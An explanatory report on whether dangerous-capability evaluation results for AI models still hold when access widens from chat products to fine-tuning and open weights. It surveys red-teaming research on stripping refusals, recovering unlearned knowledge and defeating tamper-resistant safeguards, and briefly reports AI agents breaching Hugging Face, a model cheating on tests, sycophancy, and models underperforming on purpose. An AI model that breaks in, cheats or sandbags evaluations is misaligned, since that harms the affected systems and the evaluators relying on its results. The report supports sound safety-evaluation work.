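# Whether dangerous capability results still hold when access to an AI model changes

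## Thresholds, safeguards and forms of access

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Researchers call these tests dangerous capability evaluations. Testers run each evaluation on one version of the model, with certain safeguards on or off, and make assumptions about who will use the model and what they will be able to do to it. If the model does poorly enough, the company can release it without special protections.

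Access to a model often changes after it has been tested. A company may start letting customers retrain a model that it used to offer only as a chatbot, relax the safeguards for security professionals, or publish the whole model for anyone to download. Such changes raise the question of which earlier results still hold, for Meta's Muse Spark among other models.

### Evaluations and thresholds

Some evaluations are cheap and automatic, with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a pass mark that the developer chooses beforehand. Others take weeks and involve outside experts or laboratory studies with human participants. In both cases the score means little on its own, so developers compare it with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which their own framework requires stronger protections.

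OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 did in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A Critical model introduces a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

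One model, OpenAI's Astra, has now reached the upper level. In September 2026 the company's *Path to Astra* rated it Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The definitions above are those of April 2025, and OpenAI was already revising its rules by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

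Most results that matter here are below-threshold results, meaning evaluation findings that a model has not reached a capability threshold. At OpenAI, staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, ask for deeper testing, or conclude that the model has not crossed it and recommend no further action. Company leadership makes the final decision. A below-threshold result is important because the developer then does not have to build the protections that crossing the threshold would have required. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, even without safeguards.

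How much a test finds depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI's elicitation includes testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, running the model at its strongest settings, and giving it the best available scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and lets the model work through a task in steps.

That last measure is needed because a test score doesn't distinguish refusal from ignorance. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a pass mark of 50, and a model could answer 70 of them correctly. If the model refuses 60 questions, spread evenly over the easy and the hard ones, it attempts 40 and gets 28 right, so it fails a test it has the knowledge to pass. Testers avoid this error by using a refusal-suppressed model, a version that the developer has trained or altered to answer requests it would normally refuse. Developers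 often call it "helpful-only". The AI company Thinking Machines, which describes its release policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, made its own variants by fine-tuning. It trained the finished model further, rewarding it for complying with harmful requests instead of refusing them.

In adversarial fine-tuning, testers act as attackers and train the model further, to remove its refusals or to raise its dangerous ability. OpenAI calls its version malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Removing refusals uncovers what a model already knows, while training on the dangerous subject may add to that knowledge. OpenAI adjusts its elicitation effort to the planned release, and gives fine-tuning as the example of what testers should do if the company will publish the weights. Even so, it treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use.

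### Five access regimes

An access regime is the way users reach a model and what they can do to it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with all their code and data. Five regimes matter for whether old test results still hold, and they appear here roughly in order of how much the user can do.

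A safeguarded chat product is at the narrow end of the range of access. The user types into an application that the developer runs, and the developer decides which model answers and what safeguards and other software surround it.

An API lets customers' software send requests to the model, so they can build it into their own products, automate requests and use it inside their own scaffolds. The developer still runs the model but sees less of how it is used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists monitoring as an advantage of API access but notes that providers have only a narrow view of downstream uses.

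Under approved access with fewer safeguards, the developer checks who the customer is and then lifts some restrictions, usually for people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Investigators at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face needed this kind of access after OpenAI's agents broke into the platform in July 2026. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified reverse engineering of the attack as an attack and blocked the investigators, who turned to open-weight models instead.

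Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train a model further while the developer keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The customer supplies data and uses the resulting model on the provider's machines. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, acknowledges that it creates more potential for misuse than an ordinary API, but argues that it is less risky than publishing weights because the provider can still monitor use, keep guardrails in place and revoke access.

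Open weights are model parameters published for anyone to download, run and change. People often call models released this way open source, usually inaccurately, because most developers don't publish the training code and data. The distinction hardly matters here, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and to retrain it.

The order is not strict. A developer can combine vetting with any of the hosted forms, and Thinking Machines proposes giving vetted defenders fine-tuning access and vetted safety researchers a direct view of the model's internals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses a technical hybrid in which part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, but it is still poorly understood how hard it would be for an attacker to reconstruct the missing part.

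### Safeguards in the weights and around the model

Some safeguards are built into the model's weights when developers train it to refuse harmful requests. Others operate outside the model, through software and staff that the developer controls. These filter out dangerous inputs or outputs, monitor for patterns of abuse, and ban accounts that break the rules. A safeguarded deployment is a hosted model with the developer's refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans in force. When Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it could ban and report the accounts, as CBS News recounts, because all of that use ran through its own systems.

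Neither kind of safeguard is fully reliable, even under the best conditions. In tests, sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). How much of each kind remains depends on the form of access.

| Access regime | Refusals trained into the weights | Filters, monitoring and bans around the model |
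|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded chat product | In force, though some prompts get past them | In force |
| API | In force, with the same weakness | In force, with a narrower view of end use |
| Approved access with fewer safeguards | The developer may relax them for approved users | The developer may lift some filters and keep monitoring and bans |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers' training can weaken them, even by accident | Available to the provider, if it uses them |
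| Open weights | Anyone with the skill and the computers can remove them | Gone, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |

Safeguards are weakest in the bottom row, where users hold the weights. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call these trivial for users to disable. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly conclude that once others hold the weights, the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". Removing a model's refusals takes a little more work but can be inexpensive. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Many users can skip that work by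 using a model someone else has already modified. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a common label for models with their refusals removed.

The size of the largest open models gives some protection against misuse. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This protection is limited because, as they also note, one such actor can pass an altered copy on to many others.

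Refusals are vulnerable in hosted models too. In another study cited by *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service. Ordinary customers can also weaken refusals by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes erodes them. Unlike with open weights, the provider can still monitor the altered model and switch it off.

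Another safeguard built into the weights is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can prevent adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Filtering is meant to stop the model from gaining an ability, whereas a refusal only hides it, so a successfully filtered model should score low even when testers have suppressed its refusals. The evidence is mixed, however. Casper and colleagues describe one filtered model that could still answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper, and another case in which filtering did not work.

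### Capability and residual risk

A developer can judge a release acceptable because it finds that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If the model has the capability, the developer can still judge the release acceptable if it believes its safeguards keep users from exploiting that capability. This second judgement is based on a finding about residual risk, which is the risk the developer judges to remain after applying its safeguards.

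The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, gave a model one risk score before safeguards and another after them, both measured in much the same way. OpenAI could deploy only models whose second score was "medium" or lower. In the 2025 version, OpenAI dropped this method and called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". A model that refuses every item on a fixed list of test questions may still answer someone who spends a week rephrasing them. OpenAI now covers residual risk in a separate Safeguards Report, which sets out how harm could occur in a given deployment, which safeguard addresses each route, how well each safeguard works, and what risk remains.

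A finding about residual risk applies to one form of access and has to be reassessed for another. For example, evidence that a company quickly catches and bans people who abuse its chat product is no use once people can run the model on their own computers. A finding about capability is more likely to hold when access changes, because it concerns the model itself, but whether it does depends on what the testers did to the model and whether new users can do more.

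The same distinction explains why open weights are not dangerous in themselves. A weak model with no safeguards can pose less risk than a strong model with many, and Microsoft and NVIDIA say in their paper that openness alone does not determine a system's risk. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the test at each stage of development is similarly whether the combined protections are enough for the model's "capabilities and access".

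### Why publishing weights is final

A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI cannot roll that model back in the same way because it cannot reach the downloaded copies.

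Hosting sites can take down an open-weight model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier for casual users with bad intentions, though a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and someone who wants the flaw will keep the old one. By contrast, the provider of a hosted service can change the model for every user at once, tighten a filter, or withdraw fine-tuning while leaving the chat product running. The provider has this control only while the weights stay secret. Theft would put a closed model in the same position as an open-weight one without any decision to release it, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

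Because of this asymmetry, if a below-threshold result turns out to be wrong, the developer of a hosted model can still add protections and limit further damage, but a developer that has published the weights no longer can. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open models should set their capability triggers more conservatively, at a level where a closed model might still pass. Thinking Machines emphasizes opening access in stages, moving to the next one only when the evidence supports it, so that the company can still act on what it learns early.

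## What a below-threshold result proves when access widens

Whether a developer can still rely on old tests after widening access depends on what the new users can do that the testers did not. Some notation makes this precise and shows why a result carries over in only one direction.

### The containment argument

Let A(R) be everything a user can do with a model under access regime R. For a chat product, that means every conversation the application allows. For open weights, it means every prompt, tool and round of further training that anyone can apply to a downloaded copy. Let C(R) be the best score on a dangerous capability test that any of those actions can produce. Then:

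If A(R₁) ⊆ A(R₂), then C(R₁) ≤ C(R₂).

If regime R₂ allows everything R₁ does, the best score under R₂ is at least as high as under R₁. The method that works best under R₁ is also available under R₂, and R₂ may allow a better one.

If C(R₂) is below a threshold T, C(R₁) must be below it too. So a developer that knew nobody could push its model over the threshold, even with the weights, would also know that nobody could do so through a chat product running on the same weights. But if C(R₁) is below T, C(R₂) could still be above it. Findings of danger carry over in the opposite direction. If chat users can get a model over the threshold, so can people who download it, but a high score after fine-tuning does not show that the chat product is dangerous.

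The same reasoning has helped security researchers catch bad tests. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences against tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. A "black-box" attacker can only submit images and see the answers, while a "white-box" attacker can also see inside the network. Because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, if white-box attacks do worse than black-box ones, the likely explanation is a faulty attack rather than a strong defence. Of nine published defences that claimed to withstand white-box attackers, seven depended on disrupting the standard attack. With better attacks, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

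Faulty tests matter because nobody can measure C(R) directly. Testers try some of the actions in A(R) and record their best score, M(R). Leaving aside chance variation between runs, M(R) is at most C(R), so a measured score below the threshold does not prove that C(R) is below it, even for the regime the testers had in mind. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes a capability claim that omits the elicitation conditions as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

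Measurements on language models show the expected ordering. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from 65 versions of one small Llama 3 model, all trained to suppress it. They used five prompt-based attacks and two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning. The better fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of the five prompt-based attacks on 64 of the 65 versions. It also did at least as well on 60 versions as another prompt-based attack, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team.

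The few exceptions, where a prompt outperformed fine-tuning, are consistent with the formula. Someone who has the weights can also use that prompt, so the true ceiling for open weights cannot be lower than the ceiling for prompting. But the exceptions do show that a tester who only fine-tunes can miss a capability that prompting would have revealed.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a test has 100 tasks and the capability threshold is 45 solved. The model can solve 40. Its safeguards block 90% of attempts, whether or not the model could have solved the task. Fine-tuning on the dangerous subject raises the number it can solve to 48.

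| Test condition | Tasks solved | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 4 | Little about any regime with weaker safeguards |
| Safeguards off | 40 | The model stays below the threshold if the safeguards are relaxed |
| Safeguards off, after fine-tuning | 48 | The model is over the threshold once users can train it |

The score of 40 supports relaxing safeguards if it is the most anyone can get from the model without further training. It does not support publishing the weights, because people who download them can fine-tune the model. Hosted fine-tuning raises the same problem unless the provider can reliably stop customers from training on the dangerous subject.

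The score of 4 is the least useful, though it looks the most reassuring. It is 41 points below the threshold, but the safeguards account for 36 of those points. It is also a poor estimate for the safeguarded product, since it comes from one attempt at each task. If the safeguards blocked each attempt independently, a user who tried every task ten times would get through at least once on about 65% of the tasks and solve about 26. Account bans might stop that user early, but the test did not measure that. The score of 40 is more useful even here, because chat users cannot get more out of this model than it can do without filters, however badly the filters perform.

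### Refusal and inability

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) treats refusing a task as a matter of propensity, meaning what a system tends to do, and being unable to do it as a matter of capability. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 usually declined to write harmful content, but users could trick it into doing so.

The easiest way to tell refusal from inability is to read the answers and count refusals separately from failed attempts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the public version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused the questions. A version they had trained to comply, and to do better at biology, beat the human experts.

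If a refusal-suppressed model then tries every task and still fails, inability becomes the more likely explanation.

If a model appears to be trying, a below-threshold result makes it more likely, but not certain, that the model lacks the ability, because it could have the ability without showing it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* offers a way to study such cases.

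"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back. Because the researchers knew the models had the ability, they could tell when fine-tuning failed to recover it.

Fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability the model has, for several reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, does nothing if the model never makes one. Training on worked examples may need more examples than the testers have, or may not generalise to the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that a model might underperform on purpose. They think fine-tuning could correct this where people can supply good examples, but not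 where the model's ability exceeds what people can demonstrate.

When a model scores higher after fine-tuning, it may have already had the ability or may have learned it from the training. The difference matters when deciding whether to relax safeguards, because users who cannot train the model will get only the abilities it already had. It does not affect whether to publish the weights, since people who download them can fine-tune the model too. Testers can separate the two effects by first training the model only to comply, then training it further on the dangerous subject.

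### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues also classify a system's capabilities by its "affordances", the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain from its present situation. In their example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it can find a calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability.

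Lifting a filter or connecting a browser gives a system more affordances. This expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged, so the result of a thorough test of absolute capabilities would still hold.

Fine-tuning differs because it can raise a model's absolute capabilities, sometimes with little compute. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method that greatly improved a language model's performance using 0.1% to 1% of the compute used in its original training. Publishing weights therefore gives the existing model more affordances and also lets users turn it into a more capable one. In the invented example, the rise from 4 to 40 comes from removing a restriction, but the rise from 40 to 48 comes from changing the model, so even a perfect test of the original model would have shown no more than 40.

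### When one regime does not contain the other

The containment argument holds only if the wider regime allows everything the narrower one does, and open weights do not always meet that condition. A hosted product may include a search engine, a place to run code or a private database that the developer does not publish. In that case, a low score for the weights alone is weak evidence that the hosted product would also score low.

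Tools can greatly change what a model achieves. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine security flaws in a program and had a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, look for them. The model found all nine when it ran with software that searched for suspicious patterns, supplied hand-written exploits and checked for memory errors. Without that software, it found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, although it pointed to the right line of code for two. The model evidently contributed little, and a test of it alone would have badly underestimated the whole system. Riegler and colleagues also cite work in which one unchanged model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the software around it.

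People who download weights can build tools too, and if they can reproduce everything in the hosted product, the condition holds again. They can easily add a browser or a terminal, but they may have no substitute for a private database or for a stronger closed model that works alongside the first. Testers can avoid this problem by combining the hosted tools with fine-tuning in one test, since a low ceiling there would apply to both regimes. Wallace and colleagues partly did this by training gpt-oss to use a web browser for biology and a terminal for cybersecurity.

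Tse and colleagues sort the users of open weights into four groups, from ordinary users who don't modify the model to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. For open weights, C(R) has to reflect what the strongest group can do, because its members can share what they make with everyone else.

### Attacks that improve after release

A(R) grows as people invent new methods. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a cybersecurity test when the test first came out. Other researchers later built a better scaffold, and with it the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

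A(R) can shrink as well as grow in a hosted service, because the developer can respond to new attacks, but it can only grow once the weights are published. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) recommends a safety buffer for future improvements. It allows a smaller buffer where developers keep monitoring the model and respond to what they find, but that exception is hard to justify for open weights.

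Testers usually try to compensate for their limited time by giving themselves advantages over real attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind might give its red team, which attacks a system to test it, full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with weaker ones. Other common advantages are a model whose refusals have been suppressed and the ability to fine-tune. Publishing the weights gives attackers most of these advantages, which is why Barnett and Thiergart consider the two sides essentially equal after that. A developer may still have better data, more skilled staff and more money. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. But testers have to finish before the release, and attackers then have years to work on the model.

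Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on capability. They are right if they mean that no series of failed attempts can prove that the next one will fail. But a developer deciding on a release has to judge how likely misuse is, and a failed attempt by a skilled, well-funded team is evidence about what weaker attackers will manage. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could assess misuse if testers were better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. A failed attempt is weaker evidence about what states could do, and it becomes weaker the further ahead the developer tries to predict.

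### Safety margins

Since no test covers everything, developers can leave a margin between the measured score and the threshold. Engineers do much the same when they design buildings to carry several times the expected load, a comparison that Che and colleagues draw. If m is the margin, a developer can reuse a result from R₁ for R₂ when:

M(R₁) + m < T

The margin has to cover whatever the testers missed under R₁, whatever the wider access adds, and any later improvement in methods that the developer expects. In the invented example, the model scores 40 with its safeguards off, so it stays below the threshold only if the total gain is less than 5 points, and fine-tuning alone adds 8.

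*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) sensibly recommends keeping conservative margins, but this leaves open how large they should be. A developer can justify a specific margin if someone has measured how much the untested condition raises the score, on the same test and on the same model or a closely related one. Without that measurement, the margin is a guess. The developer also cannot count points that its safeguards have taken off the score as part of the margin, as with the 41-point gap in the example.

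Even a well-measured margin suits some changes better than others. It works for another round of a familiar kind of training, where earlier gains help predict later ones. It would have been useless for the small model that went from none of the nine flaws to all of them once it had the right tools, and a developer making a change like that needs to run a new test.

The size of the gap between a model's score and the threshold can also be misleading. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system which narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task may look safe and still reach the required level by learning from material in its prompt. Two models can both solve 10 tasks out of 100 while one fails the rest at the last step and the other makes no progress on them. Testers need to check how far the failed attempts got, or give partial credit for them, before they treat the gap as a safety margin.

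Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for open models, which is also a kind of margin. Their reasons are that more people will be able to modify the model, which may make it more capable, and that nobody will be monitoring its use, so a given capability could do more harm. A developer that has already tested the model after serious adversarial fine-tuning has accounted for much of the possible gain in capability and need not subtract the same points again. It may still need a lower threshold because nobody will be monitoring use.

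### When a hosted result is enough

The case for reusing a hosted result is strongest for a weak model far below the threshold. Suppose the model in the invented example solved only 10 tasks with its refusals suppressed and good tools available, and that fine-tuning had never added more than 8 to the scores of closely related models. To reach 45, an attacker would need more than four times the largest gain anyone has measured. Another round of adversarial fine-tuning would probably not change the decision, and the developer could better spend the money on testing a stronger model.

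There can also be a technical reason to expect small gains. Wallace and colleagues expected their further training of gpt-oss to bring targeted improvements but no dramatic change in general ability, because OpenAI had already put the model through extensive reinforcement learning. This argument may not hold for a model released with little such training, since attackers may be able to make easy gains that the developer did not.

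OpenAI relied on part of this case when it released gpt-oss. It adversarially fine-tuned the model for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI self-improvement, the third area in its framework. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model was not close to the High threshold for self-improvement and that modest further training was unlikely to raise its abilities there much. That is a reasonable way to divide limited testing effort, but the claim about further training was a prediction, since they did not measure the gain.

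A low starting score is only helpful if the model really lacks the ability. The models that Che and colleagues attacked scored low because of training meant to erase what they knew, and brief fine-tuning brought much of that knowledge back. For such a model, the developer should measure the gap to the threshold from the score before the erasure training.

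## How much removing safeguards and fine-tuning change test results

A model's score on a dangerous capability test can rise for three reasons when users gain more control over the model. It may attempt tasks it used to refuse. Further training may teach it new skills. Users may also give it better tools, more time or more attempts. To set a safety margin, a developer needs to know roughly how large each effect is.

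Most of the published measurements come from independent researchers, because developers have released few of their own. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what those models could do without safeguards. Casper and colleagues, whose survey appeared in a journal in March 2026, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

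### Refusals in tests by outsiders

Outside testers usually have to test a closed model as its developer serves it, with its refusals in place. In 2026, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, through a public API and compared it with closed models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not complete one of the benchmarks.

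SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. Refusals can make such a gap look smaller than it is, because they lower the closed model's score but not the open model's. Other testers' results suggest SaferAI's overall placement was about right, at least for cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found the same on its narrower cyber tasks, and the security firm Irregular put the two models in a similar range in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

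Agreement on the ranking still leaves Claude Opus 4.7's score on the missing benchmark unknown. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives a refusal-suppressed version to, can find out what that score would have been. With an open-weight model, any competent tester can remove the refusals and measure the remaining capability.

Anthropic altered the weights of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, to remove its safeguards. As released, the model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After the change, the refusal rate fell to 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. Without altering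 the weights, Anthropic got past the refusals 64% of the time with one method and 92% with another. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM, so it has an interest in such findings, but Che and colleagues had already found that every refusal-training method they tried on Llama 3 was vulnerable to tampering.

Irregular got a different result from the same model. The released version of GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated cyberattack scenarios and completed three of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Suppressing refusals therefore could not have raised that score. The two companies' results probably differ because they asked in different ways, since an exercise on a simulated network can look like legitimate security work. Refusals did fully account for gpt-oss's zero on the biology test described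 earlier, so a developer can't measure refusals on one set of prompts and assume that they affect another test equally.

Altered open models are common. When the Financial Times tested some in May 2026, the maker of one alteration tool said people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

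### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Some developers go further than refusals and try to make a model forget dangerous material it has learned, which researchers call unlearning. Che and colleagues attacked unlearning in their 65 versions of Llama 3. They scored each version on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the eight unlearning methods.

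| Version of Llama 3 | No attack | Best prompt-based attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing unlearned | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering here means changing the model's weights, or its internal activity while it runs. With representation rerouting, prompts raised the model's score by only two points, but tampering raised it by 40. A developer that had tested only with prompts would have badly underestimated what people could do with the weights. The fine-tuning attacks were brief, using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step added more than 25 points.

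Tampering barely improved the original model (top row), so it probably taught the other models little that was new, and their 40 points came mostly from restoring what unlearning had hidden. TAR appears to be the exception, but it had damaged the model overall. The best TAR version scored 0.12 out of 1 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 0.78 for the original.

Che and colleagues also examined whether tampering could help a developer predict the success of prompt attacks that nobody had tried yet. Adversarial fine-tuning nearly always did at least as well as the best prompt, so its score works as a cautious estimate of what prompting can achieve, though it tended to be too high. Gentler changes, such as deleting some weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, tracked the success of prompt attacks more closely and better predicted which versions of a model prompts would break.

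With four attacks as predictors, including tampering modestly improved the correlation between the predicted and actual worst prompt attack, from 0.77 to 0.83. The 11 attacks also overlapped a good deal, since three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well they worked. This is a reason to try a few quite different attacks before many similar ones.

It is unclear how far the cautious estimate applies beyond this experiment. All 65 versions came from one model with 8 billion parameters, and 64 of them were snapshots from eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent trials. The team repeated the work on nine existing variants of the same model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine variants were too few to establish a reliable correlation. A developer of a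 much larger model could reasonably use a low score after fine-tuning as evidence about its chat product, if it also tested the model with its best prompts.

### Defences that failed when the test changed

Publishing weights would be less risky if safeguards could survive fine-tuning. In 2024 two research groups claimed progress towards this. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested both methods on the models the groups had published, using only the kinds of attack each group had set out to resist.

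The first method, RepNoise, trains a model so that its internal processing of harmful questions resembles random noise. Its inventors reported that a protected version of Llama 2 still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their test had no randomness, so repeating it would give the same result. Qi and colleagues ran the same attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the training settings, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack.

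The second was TAR, the method in the last row of the table above. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented it as the first method robust to rigorous attack, and its inventors claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the original tests, two of the attacks failed completely and another raised the score on biosecurity questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran these three attacks five times each, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning.

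An attacker can keep trying and discard the failures, so the best run matters more than the average one. If an attack works in one run out of five, someone who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that calls a safeguard durable after one failed attack may have been lucky.

The first TAR model's score was misleading even before any attack. It got about 25% in the benchmark's standard format, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it got more than 45% right. The inventors had independently found a problem in their training data and released a second version without this weakness. But that version often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions and scored 5% on grade-school maths, against 74% for the original model. It also complied with more harmful requests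 on other subjects than the original did.

Qi and colleagues advise developers to claim only what they have tested, and compare this with the certification of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating must withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover longer attacks or a larger set of tools. A developer could similarly report that a model's biology score stayed below 30% in the worst of five runs of a stated kind and length. This would be much more useful to someone assessing a release than calling the model "tamper-resistant".

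These were small models from 2023 and 2024, but the problem persists. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for running standard attacks on open-weight models, describes a crisis of reproducible evaluation. Papers that propose defences often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside tests find that the best resist several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives a figure of several hundred steps for unlearning methods, based on work from 2025 rather than a new test.

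Counting steps also leaves out attacks without training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal activity at much lower cost, without changing the weights. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider a much wider range of changes, including compressing a model and merging it with another. They say current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across that range.

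### Models that never learned the material

Because unlearned knowledge can be recovered, filtering the training data may be safer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text. For others, they first removed documents related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

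The researchers then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) from biology papers about the missing subject. The filtered models still scored low after 10,000 steps, so they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly broke the alternative safeguard, circuit breaking (called representation rerouting in the table).

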